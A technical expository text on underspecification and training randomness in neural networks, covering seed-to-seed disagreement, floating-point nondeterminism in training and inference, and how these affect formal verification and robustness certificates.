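Networks like these have matching scores on held-out data, but they don't always give the same labels. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' networks gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the held-out pairs, so they disagreed on roughly 680 of the 9,815. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526. On each of the other 2,763 pairs, or 28 percent of the total, some networks were right and others wrong.

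Two classifiers with the same error rate r can disagree on at most a share 2r of the inputs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on at least 2r(1 − r) of the inputs. Trained networks fall between complete agreement and independence:

| Networks and held-out data | Error rate | Observed disagreement | Minimum if errors were independent | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI | 16% | 6.9% | 27% | 32% |
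| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 37% | 48% |
| BiT on ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 24% | 28% |

The networks make many of the same mistakes, but they do not compute the same function even on the training distribution. A proof that uses only their average accuracy applies to all of them, but one that uses the label a network assigns to a particular photograph may hold for one ResNet-50 and fail for another with the same accuracy.

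The disagreements may not be arbitrary. McCoy and colleagues found eight sentence pairs that exactly half of their networks labelled correctly, and suggest that such pairs lie close to a boundary between labels that is much the same for every network. In one pair, which a person might also find hard to label, the first sentence says that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries attended a gathering, and the second says that 152 judges and lawyers did.

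Networks with nearly equal scores on a stress test can also disagree on many individual images. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two of them disagreed on 51 percent of the images. On ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on about 25 percent. Disagreement was higher on ObjectNet partly because the networks were usually wrong there, and two wrong networks can choose different labels.

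### A network inside a climate model

In all of these tests, the network's inputs do not depend on its earlier outputs. But many engineered systems contain feedback, so each output affects the next input. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Navigating the Noise* by placing thousands of networks inside a climate model.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are too large to show individual clouds. Modelers can run a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each cell, but this takes a lot of computing power, so Lin and colleagues trained networks to imitate the detailed simulation. At each half-hour step, the network receives data such as the temperature and humidity of a column of air, and returns how fast the air at each height is warming and becoming moister. The climate model uses these rates to calculate the atmosphere's state at the next step, which supplies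 the network's next input.

Small errors can accumulate in such a loop. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing deviation from the correct state by a factor a. After n steps, the deviation is

d_n = e · (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

A year contains 17,520 half-hour steps. If a is 0.999, the deviation never exceeds 1,000e. If a is 1.001, it would reach about 40 billion times e by the end of the year, but the simulation will crash long before then. A held-out test measures e. The factor a depends on how the network and the climate model together respond to states slightly off the correct path, and the test contains few such states if the training data came only from that path.

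Lin and colleagues trained 330 networks in each of nine configurations, which differed in their inputs, loss or training data. They ran each network inside a simplified climate model of an ocean-covered planet. In the standard configuration, only 42.7 percent of the networks completed a simulated year without crashing.

Much of this variation may come from differences in settings rather than the seed. Within each configuration, the researchers also drew the settings at random, including the number of layers (4 to 11), units per layer (200 to 480), learning rate and optimiser, so the 330 networks came from many different pipelines. The experiment shows that design choices that look reasonable on held-out data can lead to very different results in the loop, but it can't show how much two runs of one pipeline would differ.

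Despite a crash rate above one half, held-out error was informative about the networks that completed the year. Lin and colleagues ranked these networks by error on held-out data and by error inside the climate model, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.71 or more in seven of the nine configurations. The table shows the standard configuration and four others.

| Configuration | Mean held-out heating error (K/day) | Completed the year | Median temperature error in the loop (K) | Rank correlation |
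|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| Loss based on absolute errors | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 | 0.71 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 | 0.35 |
| No information from the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 | 0.86 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Its rate varied between networks in every configuration except the one without dropout, and Lin and colleagues found that the rate was a dominant source of variation in both kinds of error. The high correlations may therefore largely reflect that networks with more dropout did worse in both settings. They do not show that held-out error can separate networks that score almost the same, and they leave out every network that crashed.

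Comparing whole configurations shows the limits of the held-out test more clearly. Switching to absolute errors and removing dropout both improved the held-out score, but switching to absolute errors made crashes rarer and the temperature error larger, while removing dropout made crashes more common and the temperature error smaller. Training on three climates made no detectable difference on the usual held-out data but improved both stability and accuracy in the loop.

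Studies that trained only a few networks could easily have missed some of these effects. Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 29 networks per configuration to detect how removing dropout affects temperature error, and 384 to detect the effect of leaving ozone out of the inputs.

### Language models trained from many seeds

BERT is small and old by current standards, so evidence from newer models matters, but large language models are expensive to train, which limits how often anyone can repeat the training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten complete training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size use the same 300-billion-token text collection and the same settings, but differ in their initial weights and in how the text is shuffled into batches.

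The runs were mostly stable. On four benchmarks where every model size scored above chance, only two of the 50 runs had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Simple classifiers could also extract grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal vectors about equally well across training seeds.

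The models' answers to individual questions agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance. On two multiple-choice science benchmarks, kappa settled at about 0.5 between models from different seeds. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be with four equally popular answers, the models gave the same answer to about 62.5 percent of the questions. As with the image classifiers, the scores were much more stable than the outputs. But small models often guess, so larger models might agree more.

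Van der Wal and colleagues also found that scores on tests of gender bias varied considerably between seeds, but they suspect that the variation comes from unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written questions. The same problem may affect one of D'Amour and colleagues' results, in which the scores of five BERT models that differed only in their seeds were more spread out on a benchmark of stereotypes than those of the top six entries on its public leaderboard.

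Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used a task that distinguishes between rules that fit the training data equally well, which benchmarks of general ability are not designed to do. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Every question in the training data fitted both the correct grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different questions, a model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100 percent, and one that always follows the word-order rule scores 0.

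The researchers trained 80 models from different seeds for each setting. With six layers and a training set that mostly favoured the grammatical rule, most models scored close to 100 percent and some close to 0. The average is misleading here. If 80 percent of the models score 100 percent and the rest score 0, the average is 80 percent, but no model scores 80 percent.

Larger models split more clearly in one experiment and less in another. The question-forming models with three layers clustered around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently, and only the larger ones split clearly. In the other experiment, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on one-tenth questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and nine-tenths news text. Of 80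 models with 0.5 billion weights, some scored close to zero on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as random guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, all the models did about as well as guessing or better. Raising the share of exam questions above 20 percent also removed the split in the smaller model.

Since the training data included MMLU questions, this experiment doesn't test off-distribution behaviour. As with the rare foggy scenes, the failure doesn't show up in an average over all the data. The overall training loss of the 80 smaller models formed a single smooth cluster, while their loss on MMLU formed separate ones. The separate clusters in loss also show that the split didn't come simply from scoring answers as right or wrong. Replacing some layers takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it may not produce the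 same variation as 80 complete training runs.

The choice of when to stop training can matter as well as the seed. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tracked models as they learned to form questions. Training loss and held-out accuracy were stable over time and similar across seeds. For some seeds, however, accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different results kept rising and falling, and it settled only in models that had come to follow one rule consistently. Stopping an unstable run a few thousand steps earlier could therefore produce a network that has the same held-out score but forms questions differently.

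### Errors that every run shares

Some failures occur whatever the seed. The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks got only 4 percent of passives right, so picking the best run would not have produced a usable network. A shared defect like this can be a structural failure or, as with the coloured digits, the result of an inductive bias. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights, so the fault with passives could come from those weights.

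Another possible cause is an architecture that cannot learn the desired behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. One-layer networks had perfect accuracy on the lengths used in training but failed on the longer numbers at every width tried. Some three-layer networks succeeded, and a test on longer numbers could have identified them. The same test could not have helped with one layer, because there was no successful network to select.

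Lin and colleagues' climate simulations also shared some errors. The best runs from several configurations tended to be too cold in the stratosphere and too warm near the poles, although their networks had different sizes and settings. Other groups have reported similar errors. Training on three climates reduced the errors and changed their pattern, which suggests the choice of training data was partly responsible.

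Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to predict such shared errors in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*. They study models that generate physical movements, such as a path through a maze. One model learned to solve the maze, but its paths were longer on average than those in the training data. Small detours barely affect the training loss, but nearly all of them lengthen the path, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

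Nishi and colleagues predict the shift by replacing short pieces of the training paths with similar pieces from other paths, adding a little noise, and measuring the altered paths. This imitates the small errors typical of diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The method can predict, without examining a particular trained model's errors, which path lengths will become too common. If it is accurate, training with new seeds should produce much the same shift. This is an inference from the method, not a result of comparing seeds. The experiments also measure only the paths a model generates, not its responses to off-distribution inputs.

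Adding a requirement to the pipeline can help identify the cause of a shared error. If the new networks meet the requirement and score as well as before, the training task did not require the error. For example, in a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney-injury network's inputs. Held-out performance stayed the same, so that information was not necessary for it.

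*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chance of survival. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should always push the prediction in one direction, and built the answers into the tree model as constraints. The constrained model met the clinicians' expectations without losing performance. Good performance therefore did not require the original violation, which the held-out test had failed to rule out.

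## Training randomness and how it differs from underspecification

Training randomness is variation between runs of one pipeline. It is easy to confuse with underspecification because some researchers look for underspecification by comparing runs with different seeds. However, a pipeline can have either one without the other.

### Sources of variation between runs

A training run depends on chance in several places:

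| Source | What differs from run to run | Does a seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers that training starts from | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples the network sees together, and when | Yes |
| Augmentation | Random changes to the examples, such as flipping or cropping a photograph | Yes |
| Dropout and similar methods | Which units switch off at each step | Yes |
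| Hardware arithmetic | How the processor rounds long sums | No |

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds down to 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and often combine the parts in a varying order to save time, so the same sum can differ slightly between runs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003 percent in the output of one such operation. Switching this variation off in the software library they tested makes the library roughly 15 percent slower.

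To compare the sources, Summers and Dinneen gave each one its own control and varied one at a time. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and trained 100 networks for each row of this table:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23% | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25% | 10.6% |
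| Augmentation | 0.23% | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22% | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26% | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21% | 10.6% |

If each source contributed separately, the variances would add, and varying all four would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 percent. The observed standard deviation is barely higher than when any one source is varied alone.

### The effect of a single bit

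The last row of the table explains why the effects of the different sources of randomness don't add together. Summers and Dinneen fixed everything about the training run, then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks finished with about 90 percent accuracy. Any source of randomness that alters even one weight early in training can cause the same divergence, so a rounding error can have as large an effect as a new set of initial weights.

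Jordan replicated this result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and original networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different seeds. In short runs, the small change caused less disagreement than different seeds did, at 7.0 to 7.5 percent compared with about 8.5 percent.

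The result also depends on the network and the task. Summers and Dinneen found the full effect in an ImageNet classifier and a small language model. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced only about half the usual disagreement (0.30 percent instead of 0.56). In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, the same change altered no test predictions.

The effect of a small change also depends on when in training it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network with identical training noise and changed one copy slightly. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge, but the same small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5 percent of training. The researchers measured divergence by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between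 the two sets of weights. A barrier could appear merely because the two networks have their hidden units in different orders, so they reordered the units to match as closely as possible. The barrier did not shrink, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still reduce it. The disagreements that Summers and Dinneen counted are more direct evidence of different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units does not change the labels it gives.

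Fine-tuning is generally more stable than training from random weights. But Kwok and colleagues found that further pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable in both BERT and OLMo, a more recent language model.

### Separating the two concepts

A pipeline can be underspecified without any randomness. Suppose a program solves x + y = 10 by gradient descent on (x + y − 10)². Every step changes x and y by the same amount, so x − y keeps its starting value. A program that always starts at (0, 0) always returns (5, 5), and one that always starts at (6, 0) always returns (8, 2). Both programs are repeatable, but the equation gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

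Fixing the seed at 42 when training a network doesn't remove underspecification. The seed isn't part of the pipeline, so fixing it leaves the set of near-optimal networks unchanged and only selects the same member every time. It is more useful to treat any arbitrary starting point as a seed, even one built into the program. If a program with a built-in starting point didn't count as underspecified because it can return only one answer, a programmer could remove underspecification by typing any number into the code.

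The opposite case is a random pipeline with a single optimum. Adding a small penalty, 0.01(x² + y²), to the quantity that the program minimises gives it a single minimum, at about (4.98, 4.98). Gradient descent with small steps reaches this minimum from any starting point, so random starts don't change the result. The penalty makes x − y equal to 0, just as starting at (0, 0) did, but an engineer can read the penalty and judge whether it is justified, though it may still be the wrong choice for the user.

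Penalised linear models behave like this in practice. Jordan trained one repeatedly on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 percent. The accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's linear models varied more, by 0.10 percent, when all sources of randomness were active, and pairs of these models disagreed on 5.5 percent of images. Random batches probably left each run slightly to one side of the minimum, which changed the predicted labels of images near a decision boundary.

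| | One function fits best | Many functions fit about equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are identical | Penalised linear model, solved exactly | Deep network with a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic |
| Runs vary | Penalised linear model, trained from random starts | Deep network with a new seed each time |

Fixing the seed therefore gives reproducibility at best, and may not give even that, because the seed doesn't control the hardware arithmetic. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), researchers repeated eight language-model runs with the same nominal seed, and the final losses differed by up to 0.0029. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, point out that the same seed can produce a different model on other hardware or with other library versions. They also examined the documentation of 198 randomly chosen fine-tuned language models. It listed a fixed seed for 110 of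 them, 92 of which used 42, but it gave results from more than one training run for only three.

Training with several seeds reveals some of the near-optimal set, but a few runs can easily miss a behaviour that matters. If a fraction p of runs show the behaviour, the probability that k runs all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten, five runs all miss it 59 percent of the time. Concluding with 95 percent confidence that p is below 5 percent requires 59 runs in which the behaviour never occurs.

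Networks trained from different seeds can also agree because of a strong inductive bias, as all three of Khanzadeh and colleagues' networks did when they relied on the colour of the digits. More seeds might have produced the same result, and changing the architecture or settings might have been a better way to find networks that use shape.

### Sixty thousand runs of one pipeline

To measure how much ordinary runs differ in quality, Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs, changing only the seed. He did the same for 4 and 16 epochs, and also tested 60,000 untrained networks. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

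To test whether a developer gains by keeping the seed that did best, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relationship had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percent better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

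The same pattern holds for individual images. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2 percent labelled one image correctly and 60.7 percent labelled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97 percent of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the figure predicted by independence by more than two percentage points.

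This independence is between different images, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that networks make many of the same mistakes. An image that is hard for one network is usually hard for the others. But once we know how hard each image is, knowing that a network failed on one barely helps us predict how it will do on the rest.

Jordan used this idea to separate real differences in quality from noise due to the limited test set. Let eᵢ be 1 if a network gets test image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the error rate on n images is

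Var(test error) = (1/n²) · [Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

The variances of the individual errors contribute even when every network is equally good overall. The covariances are positive on average only if some networks really are better than others, so that their errors tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting the first sum and rescaling gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error, meaning error on the whole distribution that supplied the test images:

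σ̂² = (n/(n − 1)) · [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ)]

| Training length | Standard deviation on the test set | Expected if errors were independent | Estimated standard deviation of true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 64 epochs | 0.149% | 0.145% | 0.033% |

After four epochs, most of the variation reflects real differences between networks. After 64 epochs, about 95 percent of the variance comes from the limited size of the test set.

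Jordan also explains why the remaining noise is unavoidable. Suppose a pipeline is calibrated across runs, so that among the images that 30 percent of runs label "cat", 30 percent really are cats. For a task with two classes, let q be the share of runs that choose the first class for a given image. The average error rate is then the average of 2q(1 − q), while the variance of a single error is q(1 − q), half that. If true error hardly varies, the variance on a test set of n images is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. With a 5 percent error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread accurately (R² = 0.996).

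### Whether seed variation is harmless noise

These results support treating seed variation as harmless noise when the concern is average accuracy on the training distribution and training has been long and stable. A network with a lucky score is no better than the others on new data, so a developer gains almost nothing by choosing the best of many seeds.

Near-equal accuracy across runs on the training distribution is no evidence against underspecification, and such runs can still differ on individual outputs. For example, a given run has a 36.2 percent chance of labeling Jordan's first image correctly.

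The objection also fails when the test distribution changes. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and used his estimator to remove the test-set noise from five sets of results:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ImageNet validation set | 0.034% |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179% |
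| ImageNet-R, artistic versions of the objects | 0.181% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257% |

The standard deviation of accuracy on sketches is more than seven times that on the original distribution, but it is still small in absolute terms and far below the spread McCoy and colleagues found in BERT's treatment of swapped subjects and objects. Jordan estimates that a group of 50 networks would typically include two whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than one percentage point. The networks' accuracy on sketches was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001), so no general measure of quality would have identified the best network for both.

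Jordan does not settle the cause but notes that the results fit a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied a simple logistic regression model. Without pre-training, the model's behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data can depend heavily on its initial weights. Similarly, x − y in the equation example keeps its initial value during training because nothing in the objective changes it.

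Unstable training is another exception, and it can also affect familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percent for the smaller model and 2.08 percent for the larger one. For the larger model, training several times and keeping the network with the best validation score does help.

### Measurements on larger models

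Choi and colleagues found even greater instability when they fine-tuned nine language models, with up to 14 billion weights, to detect false answers to questions. They ran each of 36 setups 59 times. In one setup, with RoBERTa-large and 2,000 training examples, most runs reached about 0.97 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false answers). About one run in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing. The runs also drew different examples from a larger pool, so the initial weights and data order may not account for all the variation.

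Failed runs like these are examples of training randomness but not of underspecification. They score badly on held-out data, so they are outside the near-optimal set, and an ordinary test can catch them. But they can go unnoticed if nobody runs the test, for example when a service automatically retrains a model for each customer. Choi and colleagues point out that a failed detector may flag no answers, which looks the same as a working detector finding no errors.

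In pre-training, varying one source of randomness produces almost as much variation between runs as varying two, similar to what Summers and Dinneen found in small networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

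Models trained with different random seeds can have similar losses but different abilities. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity, a measure based on the average loss, was relatively stable between seeds, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models' predicted probabilities during training, using five of the ten seeds at each model size in van der Wal and colleagues' collection. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, even though their losses kept falling. Larger models then slowly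 became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had been before training. For rare tokens, the final models were further apart than the untrained ones, which all start with nearly uniform probabilities. The largest of these models has only 410 million weights, so the trend with size may continue in larger ones.

When a component's output is random, results vary between trained networks as well as between samples from the same network. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures the two separately for image generators, using FID, a score for how closely generated images match real ones statistically. The standard deviation of FID was 0.438 between models trained with 25 different seeds, compared with 0.137 between repeated samples from one model. Drawing ten times as many images from one model would reduce the second figure by a factor of about three, but it would not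 show what another training run would have produced.

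## Whether freezing the weights settles the meaning

A manufacturer who ships a single file might reply that differences between training runs don't concern the product. The argument has four steps:

1. Once training ends, the weights are fixed.
2. Fixed weights define one function.
3. A verifier, which is a program that proves statements about networks, can prove properties of that function.
4. The seed therefore doesn't matter to what the network means.

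This reply is strong because f(x; w) depends on the weights w but not on how training produced them, just as a theorem about the number 7 stays true even if somebody chose 7 by rolling dice.

Frozen weights stay fixed only as long as nobody changes the file. A company that retrains every month has a new file every month. Installing a file can also change its numbers, because chips that use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers round the weights. Some verifiers merge neighbouring layers to save time, so they prove theorems about slightly different weights from those the product uses.

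### One weight file, several functions

The order of addition affects rounding in a finished network, as it does during training. Software chooses the order to suit the processor and the batch size, the number of inputs it handles together.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore write the deployed network as r(x; w, E), where the environment E consists of the hardware, the software, the number format and the order of operations. Freezing the weights w does not fix E. If the order can vary from run to run, they define r to return the set of all outputs that could occur. This is the kind of box that Fritz describes in his example without probabilities.

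In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether the computing environment can make a proof fail. They used five implementations of the same network from one software library, and a verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. Then they searched the permitted changes for one that left the top two scores almost equal, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding changed the label.

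The researchers tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations and contradicted the verifier in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that used a fast but less accurate convolution method failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The researchers deliberately moved each image to the limit of what the verifier could prove, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary images cause such failures. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

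The differences are usually small. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) compared common vision networks on CPUs, on GPUs and in compiled form. In 120 of 168 comparisons, the outputs matched to within about one millionth in absolute terms, the strictest tolerance tested. A difference that small can change a label only when two scores are nearly tied.

A dishonest supplier can make a network's outputs vary as much as they like with the arithmetic used to run it, even when the weights are fixed. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden units that react to the precision or order of the arithmetic. One such network classified either 98.11 percent or 0.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly, depending on the arithmetic, and on one graphics processor, switching from one image at a time to batches of ten was enough to change the result. None of the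 ten verifier set-ups they tested detected the network that reacted to precision. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a manufacturer who buys a network from a supplier cannot rule out this behavior with a proof about real-number arithmetic.

### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

A language model with frozen weights can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a frozen model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's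 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A model with frozen weights can answer the same prompt differently because other people's requests change the size of the batch, which affects how the software divides up its sums. The resulting tiny difference in rounding can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable, and every later token depends on that choice. People often attribute this variation to graphics processors adding up the parts of a sum in a varying order, as they can during training. But Thinking Machines Lab point out that the operations a language model uses to produce an answer normally avoid this. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same answers.

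The server therefore computes a function of the whole batch, while each user sees only one prompt and one answer. A stochastic map from prompts to answers can describe what the user sees, but its probabilities depend on how busy the server is, so the same weights file would have a different map at midnight than at noon.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the order of each sum independent of the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method. But the result can still differ on another processor or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*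 reports that the number and type of graphics processors also change the answers. The effect is especially strong in models that write long chains of reasoning, because an early difference can change the rest of the chain.

### Ways to make the function definite

One solution is to name a reference environment and define the network as whatever that environment computes. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, came to this solution after a dispute over counterexamples. A verifier that claims a property is false must supply a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not another.

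The competition was scored both with and without a tolerance for counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. Without the tolerance, 62 results in the main track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. With it, the number rose to 495, because the additional counterexamples turned other verifiers' claims of proof into errors. One verifier, SobolBox, was responsible for 437 of the 495, so the rise is little evidence about verifiers in general, but it shows that a verdict can depend on a scoring convention.

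Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues fixed the software versions for the next competition and ran every counterexample on an ordinary processor (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A counterexample now refutes another verifier's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance applied. They acknowledge that these rules make the results repeatable but do not give borderline cases an "implementation-independent notion of validity".

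A manufacturer can adopt a similar rule and specify the processor, the software version and the batch size. Szász and colleagues prove that a standard method, which calculates the range of values each unit can take, is then reliable if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the product. If the verifier doesn't know the order, the calculated range for some sums misses a value that the product can return. A software update that changes the order would therefore require a new proof.

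One can also verify the program itself instead of an idealised function, and the two can differ even for a single unit. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can decrease, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.000003.

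Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 percent, an incorrect one for 3 percent, and no usable verdict for the other 86 percent. The largest network had only about 170,000 weights. Verifying the exact program is the most direct way to prove something about a product, but existing tools are far from doing it reliably.

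A safety margin often makes it unnecessary to know the exact function. Suppose a verifier proves that, everywhere in some region, the score for label y is higher than every other score by at least m. Suppose also that no permitted environment changes any score by more than δ. Then for every other label i,

r_y − r_i ≥ (f_y − δ) − (f_i + δ) ≥ m − 2δ

If m is greater than 2δ, every permitted environment gives label y, even if they compute slightly different functions. This works only if somebody proves the bound δ. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin just because it looks large, since a malicious designer can magnify the rounding errors. They suggest restricting the weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

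Fixed weights alone do not define one function, but engineers can make them do so by also fixing the environment or the arithmetic.

### Ten seeds and their certificates

A certificate is a machine-checked proof that a given network has a stated property. The most common property is local robustness, which says that small changes to one particular input x don't change the label:

if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j, then f gives x′ and x the same label

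A verifier can prove this, find a counterexample, or run out of time. For the most popular kinds of network the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Manino and colleagues say that networks with more than a few million units are still a challenge, so such proofs are mostly available for networks much smaller than modern language models.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the number of certificates depends on the seed. They trained ten small image networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They then gave a leading verifier up to five minutes per image to prove local robustness for 100 test images.

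The digit networks had nearly equal accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a certificate varied greatly. The table gives results for three values of ε on the digits and three of the six on the Mars photographs. The fourth column, calculated from the means, gives the largest standard deviation that 100 images would produce if the networks were equally good and their results on different images were independent.

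| Images and ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Most that chance would give | Correlation between two halves of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 |
| Digits, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 |
| Digits, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 |
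| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 |

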